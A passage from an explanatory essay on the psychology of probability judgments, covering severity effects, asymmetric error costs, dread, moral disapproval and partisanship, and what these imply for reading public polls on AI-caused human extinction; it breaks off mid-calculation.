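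People assign different numbers to the same probability words, partly because some events are more common than others. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, notes that "likely" rain suggests a higher probability in London than in Cairo. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, professional weather forecasters showed a similar tendency when they interpreted medical statements. For the same reason, most of Weber and Hilton's participants gave a higher number to a slight chance of stomach trouble than to a slight chance of skin cancer. But participants who thought they were equally prone to both gave skin cancer the higher number, because it is worse.

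In an extinction poll, severity and rarity have opposite effects, since human extinction is about as bad as an event can be and has never happened. A respondent who feels there is a "slight chance" of it may raise her percentage because extinction is so bad and lower it because extinction is so rare. If she has to choose a word instead, the effects reverse. She might call extinction "likely" at a credence of 10%, because that is high for something so rare, though she would never call a 10% chance of rain "likely". But if "likely" stands for a higher number when the event is worse, the severity of extinction should make her choose a weaker word. So Weber and Hilton's result gives us a reason to expect higher percentages for terrible events, but not stronger words.

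Exact numbers don't entirely solve the problem. Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' forecasts such as "70%" and found that the context still changed how certain the event seemed.

The evidence on severity and words is also mixed. Fischer and Jungermann (1996) found that people gave probability words *lower* numbers when the event was more severe. Harris objects that their participants had little left to interpret when asked what "rarely" meant, because they had just read how often such drugs cause headaches (10 cases in 1,000). He also points out that Weber and Hilton found a reliable effect only in four scenarios borrowed from an earlier study: a wart, a twisted ankle, a stomach complaint from too much coffee, and a flu shot with possible life-threatening side effects. Only the flu shot was grave, and the patient still had to decide whether to have it. Harris thinks that decision explains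 the effect. He may be right, but with a single grave scenario, anything else unusual about flu shots could have produced the same result.

### When a low estimate is the worse mistake

Weber's own explanation is that people care whether their estimates are too high or too low. Someone who underestimates her chance of skin cancer may skip the check-up that would have saved her, while overestimating it leads only to a few unnecessary appointments, so she leans towards a high estimate. This is an *asymmetric loss function*, in which errors in one direction are worse than errors of the same size in the other.

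The same thing happens with prices. In an experiment by Birnbaum and Stegner, people acting for either the buyer or the seller of a used car judged its "true" value. Weber illustrates the result with an old Volvo that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. If the mechanic's opinion gets a weight of 0.7, the weighted average is $2,150. A buyer and a seller both have this evidence, and both are trying to state the true price. The buyer is afraid of paying too much and might move down by a quarter of the $500 gap between the two opinions, to $2,025, while the seller might move up by the same amount, to $2,275.

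To apply this to extinction, suppose a respondent isn't sure what probability to give. She thinks that after a year of study she would settle on one of five figures: 0.1% (which she gives a 25% chance), 1% (35%), 3% (25%), 10% (10%) or 30% (5%). The median of this invented distribution is 1% and its 90th percentile is 10%. Her credence today is the weighted average of the five figures, about 3.6%.

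Now suppose she thinks that each percentage point of underestimation costs nine times as much as a point of overestimation. Let F(r) be the probability that the right figure is r or lower. If she raises her answer slightly above r, she expects to lose 1 × F(r) per point from overestimating and to save 9 × (1 − F(r)) from underestimating less. She should keep going up until the two are equal:

F(r) = 9 × (1 − F(r)), so F(r) = 9/10

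Her best report is the 90th percentile of her own uncertainty, which is 10%. The expected costs of four possible answers confirm it:

| Answer | Expected cost of overestimating | Expected cost of underestimating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 25.7 | 25.9 |
| 3% | 1.4 | 18.5 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 9.0 | 16.4 |
| 30% | 26.4 | 0 | 26.4 |

If overestimating and underestimating the risk are equally bad, she should report the median, 1%. If underestimating is 99 times worse, she should report 30%, the highest figure she considers possible. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases may instead think overestimating is nine times worse, and should then report the 10th percentile, 0.1%. So two people with the same uncertainty, and the same credence of 3.6%, could answer 10% and 0.1%.

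This shading depends on the respondent's uncertainty as well as on the penalties for error. A respondent who was sure that 1% was the right figure would say 1% whatever the penalties.

### Poisonous apples and falling bombs

This is hard to test with real dangers because the worst ones also tend to be the rarest. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, used an imaginary apple orchard instead. Participants in an online study saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, too many to count, with each cell standing for a tree. They estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would get a bad apple if she picked at random. One group read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and the other that they were sour. Both groups saw the same three grids, in which the bad trees made up less than 5%, 50%, and more than 90% of the orchard.

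The poison group gave higher answers. The statistics in Harris's thesis imply an average increase of about 5 percentage points among the 73 participants left after exclusions (of people who ranked the three grids in the wrong order, for instance). In two repeats, with 100 and 227 participants, the increase was about 3 points. These differences are small, and both repeats only just reached statistical significance.

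Two further experiments, reported in the thesis but not in the article, found no effect. Participants estimated the chance that a bomb, which a plane short of fuel had to drop, would hit the land beside a river rather than fall harmlessly into the water. The land was a crowded city for one group and empty fields for the other, but both groups gave about the same chance. With only 61 and 110 participants, the experiments could easily have missed a difference of 3 points. Harris suggests another reason, that the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, whereas nobody could do anything about the bomb.

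So the team varied control directly. In the next experiment, all 192 participants judged the poisonous orchard. One group read that the farmer had tried everything and had no way left to protect his daughter. The other read that he was considering an electric fence, which might also hurt her, and wanted an estimate to help him decide. The second group's estimates averaged about 3 points higher. In a final experiment, 205 people judged a scenario in which debris from air force training flights fell on either a town or a wasteland. Severity raised estimates only when the air force still had a decision to make about the site. The test of whether control changed the effect of severity was not significant, although the four averages fitted the pattern Harris had predicted.

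Asymmetric costs explain this well, because an error costs nothing if nobody is going to act on the estimate. Fear explains it less well, since the same poison threatens the girl in both versions and people are usually more afraid of dangers they can't control. (Fear may still raise answers in other ways, which the next section considers.)

The orchard experiments don't show whether people shade what they believe or only what they report. Harris thinks they shade the belief. He cites a bargaining experiment in which buyers and sellers of a used truck estimated each other's limit price. The estimates were biased in the estimator's own favor, even though the other side never saw them. When their opponents later disclosed their real limits, some participants decided that they were lying. If poll respondents are like this, their shaded answers are sincere and anonymity won't remove the shading.

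### Arousal and imagination

In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* (2010), Vosgerau explained the link between stakes and probability without reference to the consequences of errors. He argued that having a stake in an outcome is arousing, and that people mistake their arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. This would raise the stated probability of good outcomes as well as bad ones. He reported four studies in support, one of them with soccer fans. But in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis* (2016), de Molière and Harris could not reproduce his results, and their Bayesian meta-analysis favoured no effect.

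If arousal raises the stated probability of bad outcomes, it should do the same for good ones. Harris tested good outcomes in four studies with visual displays and found no rise. He takes this as support for the cost account, because he thinks people lose nothing by underestimating a good outcome. Weber had argued that such pessimism is harmful because optimism can be self-fulfilling. If she is right, Harris's result counts against the cost account as well as the arousal account.

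*Losses loom more likely than gains* (Bilgin, 2012) explains the effect by imagination. In five experiments, losses attracted attention, people then imagined them, and what they imagined seemed more likely. *Understanding the coherence of the severity effect and optimism phenomena*, a 2017 review, also uses attention as an explanation, but notes that good and bad things can both attract more of it than neutral ones. Imagination alone can't easily explain why the electric fence made a difference, because the girl's death was equally easy to picture in both versions. Imagination may matter more in AI polls, since respondents have seen films about killer machines and have no grid of coloured cells from which to estimate the probability.

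### "Risk" as likelihood times harm

When a poll asks about a "risk", as Politico's did, respondents may weigh the chance and the harm together. In symbols, risk in this sense is

R = p × h

where p is the probability and h the harm. A person who uses the word this way isn't biased or even uncertain.

Suppose a poll respondent calls a risk significant if it amounts to at least 100 expected deaths, such as a 10% chance of a disaster that would kill 1,000 people. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so it meets that threshold at a probability of 100 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 80 million. By this standard, even someone who agreed with the tournament's lower median, 1 in 30 million, could truthfully have told Politico's pollsters that the risk was "significant".

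Few respondents will do this calculation, and eight billion deaths may not feel eight million times worse than a thousand. But even if harm grows only with the square root of the number of deaths, the same person should call extinction a significant risk at about 1 in 28,000. A careful reader has no reason to consider the harm when a question asks *how likely* extinction is.

### From the orchard to extinction

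Harris and colleagues could change what the apples did to the girl and leave the trees as they were. We can't do the same with extinction, because there is no mild version of it. An AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be a different event with a probability of its own. (A later section describes experiments that vary severity on purpose.)

The effect could well be larger for extinction than for apples. People looking at the orchard could see roughly what the right answer was, which limited how far they could plausibly adjust it. Someone who thinks the probability of extinction could be anything from 0.1% to 30% can adjust her answer much more, and the invented respondent above moved from 1% to 10% without changing her beliefs. But this is an inference from the theory. The orchard experiments don't show what happens at very small probabilities, because the answer scale had steps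 of 5 points. Even people who read about sour apples gave an average of 13% for the first experiment's grid with under 5% bad trees.

It also matters whether respondents think anyone will act on their answers. A poll that asks about extinction and then about a pause in AI development can seem like a request for policy advice. A respondent who thinks politicians will read the results has a reason to state a higher probability than she believes, whereas one who thinks nobody can stop AI does not. No published experiment appears to have tested this for extinction. Comparing the two kinds of respondent wouldn't be enough, because people who believe that governments can stop a dangerous AI may also expect them to do it, and so think extinction less likely.

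## How dread and worry enter the answer

Someone can calmly overstate a danger because guessing too low would be worse for her than guessing too high. Fear is a separate reason she may give a high answer. Some extinction polls ask about feelings directly, but people may also consult their feelings when asked how likely extinction is.

### Dread and the unknown

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published an influential study of what makes a technology seem risky. In their approach, the *psychometric* study of risk, participants rate hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and cars on many scales. These include how well people can control the hazard, how many it could kill at once and how new it is. People who rate a hazard as uncontrollable usually rate it as catastrophic too, so researchers use factor analysis, which a later section explains, to reduce the many scales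 to a few underlying dimensions, or factors.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001), a review of research on emotion and risk, describes two factors that mostly explain how people judge risks. The dread factor combines a perceived lack of control, feelings of dread and the potential for catastrophe. The unknown factor covers hazards that seem new, unobservable, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. Laypeople's judgments of risk correlate highly with dread, according to a summary of this work in *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015). Slovic reported in 1987 that people also want stricter regulation of the hazards they dread most.

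Part of the correlation between dread and risk may come from how dread is measured. The cloud computing paper describes the dread component as also capturing severity and probability, and if so, it would almost certainly correlate with judged risk. Holtgrave and Weber addressed this problem in 1993 by using probabilities and outcomes to predict how risky people found various financial, health and safety hazards. Adding the dread scales improved their predictions, so dread contributed something that the probabilities and outcomes didn't. Because they were predicting judgments of risk rather than probability, their result bears directly on a poll in which people call the risk from AI "significant", but much less on one in which they give the probability of extinction as a percentage.

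Extinction by AI looks like an extreme case on both factors, because it would be catastrophic, uncontrollable and entirely new. But this is a guess from the definitions, and direct ratings are scarce. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found almost no empirical work on artificial general intelligence, the kind of system most extinction scenarios involve. Also, not everyone who sees a threat feels dread. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), a questionnaire that measures perceived threat separately from fear, treats perceiving a threat as necessary but not sufficient for fear.

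### Likes and dislikes

Dangerous activities tend to be useful, because people put up with danger only when they get something for it. Yet people judge the technologies they consider risky to be less beneficial. Slovic and his collaborators explain this by the *affect heuristic*, in which people use their general like or dislike of a technology to judge both its risk and its benefit. If they dislike it, they judge its risk to be high and its benefit to be low.

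Finucane and colleagues tested this explanation in 2000 by telling people about a technology's benefit but not its risk. People who learned that the benefit was high judged the risk to be lower, and people who learned that the benefit was low judged the risk to be higher. If this carries over to AI, a news story about a drug discovered with AI should make AI seem less dangerous, even if it contains no information about danger.

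The participants may have assumed that engineers take more care over a very useful technology, in which case the benefit was indirect evidence about the risk. That defence doesn't work for an older experiment by Johnson and Tversky, which Loewenstein and colleagues also describe. People who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher risk estimates for causes of death such as floods and disease than people who had read happy ones, even though a sad article is not evidence about floods.

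Fear can also produce incoherent answers. In a 1993 study, people offered to pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance against death from all possible causes, although the second policy also covers terrorism. Terrorism is easier to picture than "all possible causes." The cause is also vivid in a question about AI destroying humanity.

These experiments don't explain why someone dislikes AI in the first place. (The legal scholar Dan Kahan's answer, that feelings about a hazard follow group identity, belongs to the next section.)

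### Seven dollars or ten

Concern is a poor guide to credence for another reason, which is that people's fear hardly changes when the probability does. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked participants how much they would pay to avoid a brief but painful electric shock. Others said how much they would pay to avoid losing $20. Loewenstein and colleagues, who include Hsee, give the figures:

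| Outcome to avoid | Payment at a 1% chance | Payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose by a factor of 99, payments to avoid losing the money rose by a factor of 18, but payments to avoid the shock rose by less than a factor of 1.5. Suppose an analyst saw only the payments and assumed they were proportional to the probabilities. If she took the $10 payment to mean a 99% chance of a shock, she would take the $7 payment to mean about 69%, when the real chance was 1%. For the $20 loss, the same assumption would give her 5.5%, which is also too high but much closer.

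Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argue in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that strong feelings make people more sensitive to the difference between impossible and possible, and between nearly certain and certain, but less sensitive to changes in probability in between. The pattern holds for pleasant outcomes too. When the probability changed, students' valuations of a $500 tuition discount changed more than their valuations of a $500 coupon towards a dream trip to Paris and Rome.

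In several experiments from the 1970s, researchers recorded participants' heart rate or sweating during a countdown to a possible electric shock. Participants showed more arousal when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of the shock made no difference unless they knew it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people picture the outcome itself, and that the picture is much the same whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million.

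The clearest comparison comes from Weber and Hsee, who asked the same participants to price a set of risky investments and to rate how worried they would be while waiting for the result. The prices varied with the probabilities of gain and loss. Worry was far less sensitive to those probabilities, and their effect on it was not statistically significant.

If concern about AI works like this, Quinnipiac's 73% may measure little more than how many people regard a threat to human survival as possible. Once someone thinks the threat is possible, thinking it more likely may add little to their concern. This would also explain why around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports, while the public in other surveys considers catastrophe unlikely.

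These experiments show that we can't infer how likely people think an event is from how much they worry about it. They don't show that fear distorts the probability people state. The experimenters told participants the chances, so the person who paid $7 would presumably have said the shock was 1% likely if asked.

### Three ways to measure a health risk

Health researchers have built this distinction into their questionnaires. Most people know they are very unlikely to get a brain tumour, but some of them are afraid of one, and some can easily imagine being diagnosed. *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* uses this example to introduce three kinds of risk perception. *Deliberative* risk perception is a reasoned judgment of likelihood, *affective* risk perception is worry or fear, and *experiential* risk perception is a gut-level sense of being vulnerable.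 *Analysis of the components of cancer risk perception and links with intention* traces this gut-level sense to learned associations.

Ferrer and colleagues published a questionnaire for all three in 2016, the Tripartite Model of Risk Perception, or TRIRISK. It has 18 items, only one of which uses a numerical scale. *Assessment tools for disease risk perception in chronic patients*, a review of such instruments, puts its overall reliability at 0.93 on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when the answers to all the items rise and fall together. For 18 items, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.42 between any two of them, since

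(18 × 0.42) ÷ (1 + 17 × 0.42) ≈ 0.93

Two items of the same kind presumably correlate more strongly than this, and two items of different kinds less strongly. The three kinds of risk perception are clearly related, but a person's answer about one only loosely predicts her answers about the others. The questionnaire separated the three kinds well for heart disease and less well for cancer and diabetes. Cancer may be the better comparison for extinction, since many people dread it. If so, the three kinds would be harder to separate in polls about extinction, where pollsters most need to separate them.

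In 2018 Ferrer and colleagues found that the affective part of risk perception best predicted people's motivation to protect themselves. A campaigner who wants to know how many voters will act on their views about AI might therefore learn more by asking about worry than about likelihood. But a planner who needs a probability bound should ask for the deliberative judgment, and a questionnaire that adds all three parts together would not help her.

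### Seventy-one futures

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, is the most detailed survey to separate what people expect of AI from how they evaluate it. The survey used 71 short statements about what AI might do or be in ten years, from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". Each of 1,100 Germans rated a random 15 of them, so each statement received about 230 ratings. Participants used six-point scales to say whether the development would happen, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was and whether it was positive or negative. The last question began "Assuming this development comes true", according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which compares the same Germans with 119 academic AI experts.

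Likelihood and value were almost unrelated. Their correlation was 0.054 across the 71 statements, so differences in value account for about 0.3% of the variation in likelihood. Across people, the correlation was 0.039. People expected some things they disliked, such as criminals misusing AI, as well as some things they liked, such as AI making medical diagnoses. By contrast, value was closely related to perceived risk (−0.80 across the statements) and to perceived benefit (0.90).

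This suggests that people can keep the two questions apart when the wording makes clear that they should. If disliking a development generally led people to give it a higher likelihood, the disliked developments should have been rated as more likely. But wishful thinking would have had the opposite effect, and the two could cancel out. The statements also differ in how likely they really are, which could hide a modest effect of feeling.

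The near-zero correlation across people hides a stronger relationship. Those who saw more risk in AI expected more of the developments to happen (0.212), and so did those who saw more benefit (0.143), even though people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit (−0.639). From these three correlations we can work out the standardised weight of perceived risk in predicting expectation when perceived benefit is held constant:

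(0.212 + 0.143 × 0.639) ÷ (1 − 0.639²) ≈ 0.51

The weight on perceived risk is substantial. Of two people who think AI equally useful, the one who thinks it riskier gives noticeably higher likelihood ratings. The weight on perceived benefit is nearly as large, at 0.47. Because value ratings rise with perceived benefit and fall with perceived risk, the two effects almost cancel in the correlation between likelihood and value.

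Fear could explain the weight of risk, but it does not easily explain the weight of benefit. A simpler explanation is that some people think AI will be powerful, and so expect both more harm and more benefit from it. Some participants may also give high ratings on every scale.

The experts separated likelihood from value less well than the public did. The correlation between the two was 0.393 among experts, so those who expected more from AI also tended to think better of it. They may have chosen their field because they believed in it, or believe in it because they like it. The sample was small and came largely from the researchers' own contacts and published address lists, so the difference needs to be replicated, but it is a reason not to assume that feelings affect only laypeople.

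The individual ratings are stranger than the correlations. Brauner and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from −100 to +100:

| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Personal risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −66.1 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | 57.2 | −45.8 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −43.4 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −28.7 | 64.6 | −43.3 |
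| improves our health | 19.7 | 5.2 | 23.8 |

On average, the German participants thought the destruction of humanity about as bad as the use of AI judges and less of a personal risk, even though they thought it more likely. They therefore can't have been judging risk by multiplying likelihood by harm. Dread doesn't obviously explain the result either, since people presumably dread extinction more than AI judges.

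The score of −43.4 is partly explained by the six-point scale, which can't show how much worse extinction is than anything else on the list. But the score could still have been lower. It equals about 2.4 on a scale from 1 (negative) to 6 (positive), so many participants must have chosen something milder than the worst option for the end of humanity. Some may have been careless, and others may have found the statement too silly to rate seriously. Whatever the reason, such noisy answers weaken every correlation that depends on them, including the reassuring one between likelihood and value.

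### When fear lowers the answer

Fear may make answers too high, and Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, think it can also make people dismiss the danger. They draw on *terror management theory*, according to which people reminded of their death defend themselves by minimising or avoiding the subject. When the team tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best.

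The test fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people found extinction unlikely and so weren't moved by it. Better evidence for avoidance comes from health campaigns. Leventhal and Watts showed visitors to a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer that varied in how frightening they were. People who saw the most frightening film were less willing to have an X-ray afterwards, but they cut down on smoking. They evidently took the danger seriously and didn't want to find out whether they were already ill.

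A planner therefore can't correct for dread by lowering everyone's answer. Fear may push some respondents up to 50% and others down to zero, widening the range without changing the average. Rethink Priorities estimates that 13% would put the probability of extinction at exactly zero, and some of them may be avoiding the thought rather than reporting a belief.

### Can feelings be evidence?

Feeling in an answer is not always an error. Worry could sensibly combine how likely a person thinks extinction is with how bad she thinks it would be, and so be a better guide to what she should do than her probability estimate alone. But we can't infer that estimate from her worry unless worry rises reliably with the probability, and the shock experiments give us reason to doubt that it does.

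A bolder defence is that feelings contain information that people can't put into words. Antonio Damasio and colleagues had people draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card and two paid $50, but the $100 decks also contained occasional losses large enough to make them a bad bet overall. After some experience, healthy players began to show a stress response in their skin just before they drew from a bad deck. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex showed no such response. They went back to the bad decks sooner after a loss and often went bankrupt, although they reportedly understood the game and wanted to win.

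Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the result depends on how Damasio's team built the decks. If the risky decks had been the better bet, fear would have cost the healthy players money, as it has cost many employees who kept their pensions in bonds. In the actual experiment, the healthy players' fear was informative because they had already drawn from the bad decks and lost, but nobody has had that experience with human extinction. Someone's unease about AI may still reflect relevant experience, such as software that failed or companies that hid their accidents. That experience would give them some reason to expect trouble, but little basis for choosing between an extinction probability of 2% and one of 1 in 30 million.

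An experiment could test whether fear unrelated to AI raises people's estimates of extinction risk. Half the respondents would watch an alarming film about, say, a shipwreck, and the other half would watch a dull one. Everyone would then give a probability for extinction from AI. If feelings affect the answers only by summarizing what people know about AI, the two groups should give the same answers on average. If the frightened group gives higher answers, unrelated fear is raising them. Johnson and Tversky's result with sad articles suggests that unrelated feelings would raise estimates, at least for more ordinary dangers.

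Pollsters could then check whether the film influenced answers by reminding some respondents that it might have left them on edge. Research on feelings as information, which Loewenstein and colleagues summarise, shows that a mood affects people's judgments less, or not at all, once they attribute it to an irrelevant source. Respondents who got the reminder should therefore give lower answers than those who didn't. The reminder shouldn't reduce fear that came from years of watching technology companies, because the film didn't cause that fear.

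A pollster could also test whether worry has predictive value by asking the same people to forecast AI events that will be settled within a year, such as whether a company will report that one of its systems has escaped its controls. Worry has predictive value if worried respondents forecast these events more accurately than equally knowledgeable calm respondents, rather than just giving higher numbers for every bad event, including those that don't happen.

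## Moral disapproval and support for regulation

People can blame the builders of a dangerous machine, and may want a government to stop them, but they can't blame anybody for an earthquake, even if they dread it. Blaming the builders or wanting them stopped could change the probability people state.

### A mother's reason for leaving

Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016), in *No Child Left Alone*, asked people online to judge how much danger a child was in while a parent was away. In one story a ten-month-old sleeps for 15 minutes in a car in a cool underground garage. In another an eight-year-old reads in a coffee shop for 45 minutes, a block from home. Within each story, only the reason for the mother's absence varied. She went to work, volunteered for a charity, relaxed, met a lover, or was unintentionally kept away when a car hit her and knocked her unconscious.

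The 1,328 participants rated the danger to the child from 1 to 10. UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) gives an average rating of 6.99, and the most common rating was 10. Participants thought a child was in more danger if the mother had left on purpose than if an accident had kept her away, and in the most danger if she had gone to meet a lover. Their ratings of how wrongly she had behaved followed the same order. According to Boise State Public Radio's *Why Do We Judge Parents* (2016), those ratings ranged from just over 3 out of 10 for the accident to nearly 8 for the lover.

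If anything, the real danger should follow the opposite order, because a mother who plans to leave can give the child a phone or go over the safety rules. But participants may have reasoned that a woman who leaves a baby to meet a lover is careless in other ways too. The stories fixed the place, the time and the child's age, but not the parent's character, so her reason for leaving could be evidence about the danger. This doesn't easily explain why, when the researchers replaced the mothers with fathers, participants treated leaving for work much like leaving by accident, which they had not done for mothers. It would be odd to think that working fathers are careful and working mothers are not. But the difference was small, and Thomas wanted to see it replicated before giving it much weight.

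The researchers also tried to reduce the effect. They expected people to rate the danger lower if they could condemn the mother in a separate question, but adding that question made the influence of moral judgment stronger. They then asked participants to list what might actually happen to the child, which made no difference. If people judge AI in the same way, a pollster can't remove the influence of disapproval on likelihood estimates just by asking separately whether AI companies are behaving badly.

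The participants rated "danger", which is not quite a probability. *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure* (O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues, 2023) came closer by asking 841 US residents to rate, again from 1 to 10, a person's risk of catching the virus from a single event. In one story, Joe is stuck in a lift with five strangers for 25 minutes. In one version he is on his way to restore an elderly neighbour's air conditioning in dangerous heat, and in another he is going to buy cocaine. His errand does not affect the air in the lift, although a participant might guess that a man buying cocaine is less likely to wear a mask.

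Across six stories of this kind, people judged the exposure riskier when the reason was bad than when it was good, but only by 0.11 standard deviations. If ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, that would be about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The participants' own politics had a larger effect, with someone one standard deviation more conservative than average giving ratings 0.20 standard deviations lower. Relihan, in Science News' *Moral judgments about an activity's COVID-19 risk can lead people astray*, calls the moral effects small but potentially consequential, because people may see the same moralised stories repeatedly on social media.

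Disapproval can also affect beliefs about a policy's effects. O'Connor and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Liu and Ditto changed people's views on whether the death penalty is wrong. Participants then changed their estimates of whether it deters crime and how likely it is to kill innocent people.

### Distrust of AI companies

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had little. Many of these people presumably think the companies are doing something wrong. The companies build their systems on purpose, and partly for money, so they are more like the mother in the child experiments who chose to leave her child than the mother who was hit by a car. Disapproval of the companies might therefore lead people to state a higher probability of extinction.

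No published study appears to have shown this, and the analogy has a weakness. A mother's errand makes no difference to what happens in the garage, but the honesty and care of a company's leaders do affect how safe its products are. Suppose a respondent puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% if the leaders are candid about the dangers and at 5% if they hide them. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that they hide them, her credence is

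0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

After a scandal she trusts the companies less and raises the 20% to 90%, which raises her credence in a catastrophe to 4.6%. An answer of 4.6% would report that credence accurately. If she is also angry and tells the pollster 10%, the extra 5.4 points come from disapproval, but the pollster sees only the 10%.

So a correlation between distrust and stated probability wouldn't settle the question. Researchers would need to vary a morally relevant detail that has no bearing on the danger, as Thomas and colleagues did. They could describe an AI system with the same test results and outside inspectors each time, and vary only whether its owner wants to pay for a children's hospital or a yacht. Even then, some respondents might think the owner who wants a yacht is more likely to have bribed the inspectors.

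### Disliking the cure

A policy preference can affect an answer even when the respondent blames nobody. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that people doubt a problem when they dislike its usual solution. Campbell explains that the solution can be more immediately threatening than the problem (Duke University, *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently*, 2014). Three of the paper's four studies concerned climate change, where the best-known solutions involve government regulation. Campbell and Kay attribute part of Republicans' scepticism about environmental science to a conflict between those solutions and Republican values.

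Their fourth study, on violence by home intruders, found a similar tendency among liberals. According to Bangor Daily News (2014), liberals expressed much more concern about this violence when they read that gun control would reduce it than when they read that gun control would increase it.

The intruder result concerns worry, however, and people can sensibly express more worry about a problem when they know of a good remedy, because their worry might help bring about the remedy. People can also reasonably doubt a danger when someone presents it together with a policy. If a campaigner describes a threat and then asks for a new tax, a listener who opposes the tax may wonder whether the campaigner exaggerated the threat to get it. She is then discounting the evidence because its source stands to gain if she believes it.

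For AI, aversion to solutions should depend on which solution people have in mind. Since 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards, few can have a motive to deny the danger to avoid such standards. A halt to development is more divisive. People who think a halt would let China take the lead, or whose jobs depend on AI, may prefer to believe that extinction is unlikely. The same mechanism could also lead people to rate the risk higher, since someone who wants strict regulation to protect artists or jobs may find it convenient to believe that AI could also kill everyone.

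*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development and banning some systems. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support regulation, while people who trusted AI companies and their technology wanted less of it.

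The natural reading is that people want regulation because they think AI is dangerous, but the reverse is also possible, and a third attitude may lie behind both. Let X be a person's perceived risk and Y her support for regulation, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Let Z be something else, such as a general dislike of technology companies, measured in the same way. Consider three models, with an invented correlation of 0.4:

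Y = 0.4X + other influences

X = 0.4Y + other influences

X = 0.63Z + other influences, and Y = 0.63Z + different other influences

If the "other influences" are unrelated to everything else in the model, all three models produce the same correlation between X and Y, because 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.4. In the first model, perceiving risk leads people to support regulation. In the second, wanting regulation leads them to report more risk, and in the third, neither affects the other. A larger sample would estimate the 0.4 more precisely but wouldn't show which model produced it. Adjusting for trust could help rule out the third model if trust were the only thing behind both answers, but it can't distinguish the first from the second. To do that, researchers have to change either perceived risk or support for regulation and see whether the other changes, as Campbell and Kay did with the solution.

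### What people know and who they are

Some disagreements about danger depend more on group membership than on knowledge. Kahan (2015), in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, argues that people reason about disputed facts both to learn what science has established and to stay in good standing with people who share their values. On this view, feelings about a hazard like climate change come from the group, and a survey question about it may measure which group a person belongs to.

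His clearest evidence concerns evolution. He gave about 2,000 Americans an 18-item test of how well people understand and use scientific information. Among people with average scores, about 80% of the less religious and 30% of the more religious agreed that humans developed from earlier species of animals. Higher scores didn't close this gap. A religious person in the top 1% had only about a 23% chance of giving the scientific answer, although she would probably answer a very hard question about conditional probability correctly.

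Kahan then reported that the gap between religious and non-religious people disappears when the sentence is changed slightly to begin "According to the theory of evolution". Religious respondents evidently knew the theory and had been answering a different question. Kahan makes the same argument about climate change. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, describes a test of climate knowledge designed to separate what people know from who they are, and he concludes that people with opposed values disagree little about what climate scientists have found.

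Kahan's evidence shows that the original item is a bad test of scientific knowledge, but not that the religious respondents were insincere. Someone can know what the theory of evolution claims and believe that it is false. A respondent's answer to the original question may have accurately reported her belief, which the reworded question didn't measure.

The rewording also has no good equivalent for AI. If a pollster asked how likely extinction is "according to AI researchers", liberals and conservatives might well agree, but they would be guessing at other people's opinions. Those researchers' estimates differ by large factors, so there is no established answer for respondents to know. A planner who wants respondents' own probability estimates has to ask for them directly, and then identity can affect the answers again.

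### Paying partisans to be right

The previous examples don't show whether people believe what they say. One way to test this is to reward correct answers. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties usually differ. In the first experiment, according to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), some respondents entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved their chances of winning. The rewards reduced the gaps between the parties by about 55%, according to the summary quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Ignorance and Partisan Bias Go Down When Survey Respondents Are Rewarded*.

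The second experiment also paid some people for admitting that they didn't know. A small calculation shows why this matters. Imagine a Democrat who has to say whether unemployment rose or fell under a Republican president. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it fell, but she enjoys saying that it rose, and the enjoyment is worth b cents to her. With a payment of w cents for the correct answer, she expects to gain 0.7w from answering "fell" and 0.3w + b from answering "rose". She gives the answer she believes if

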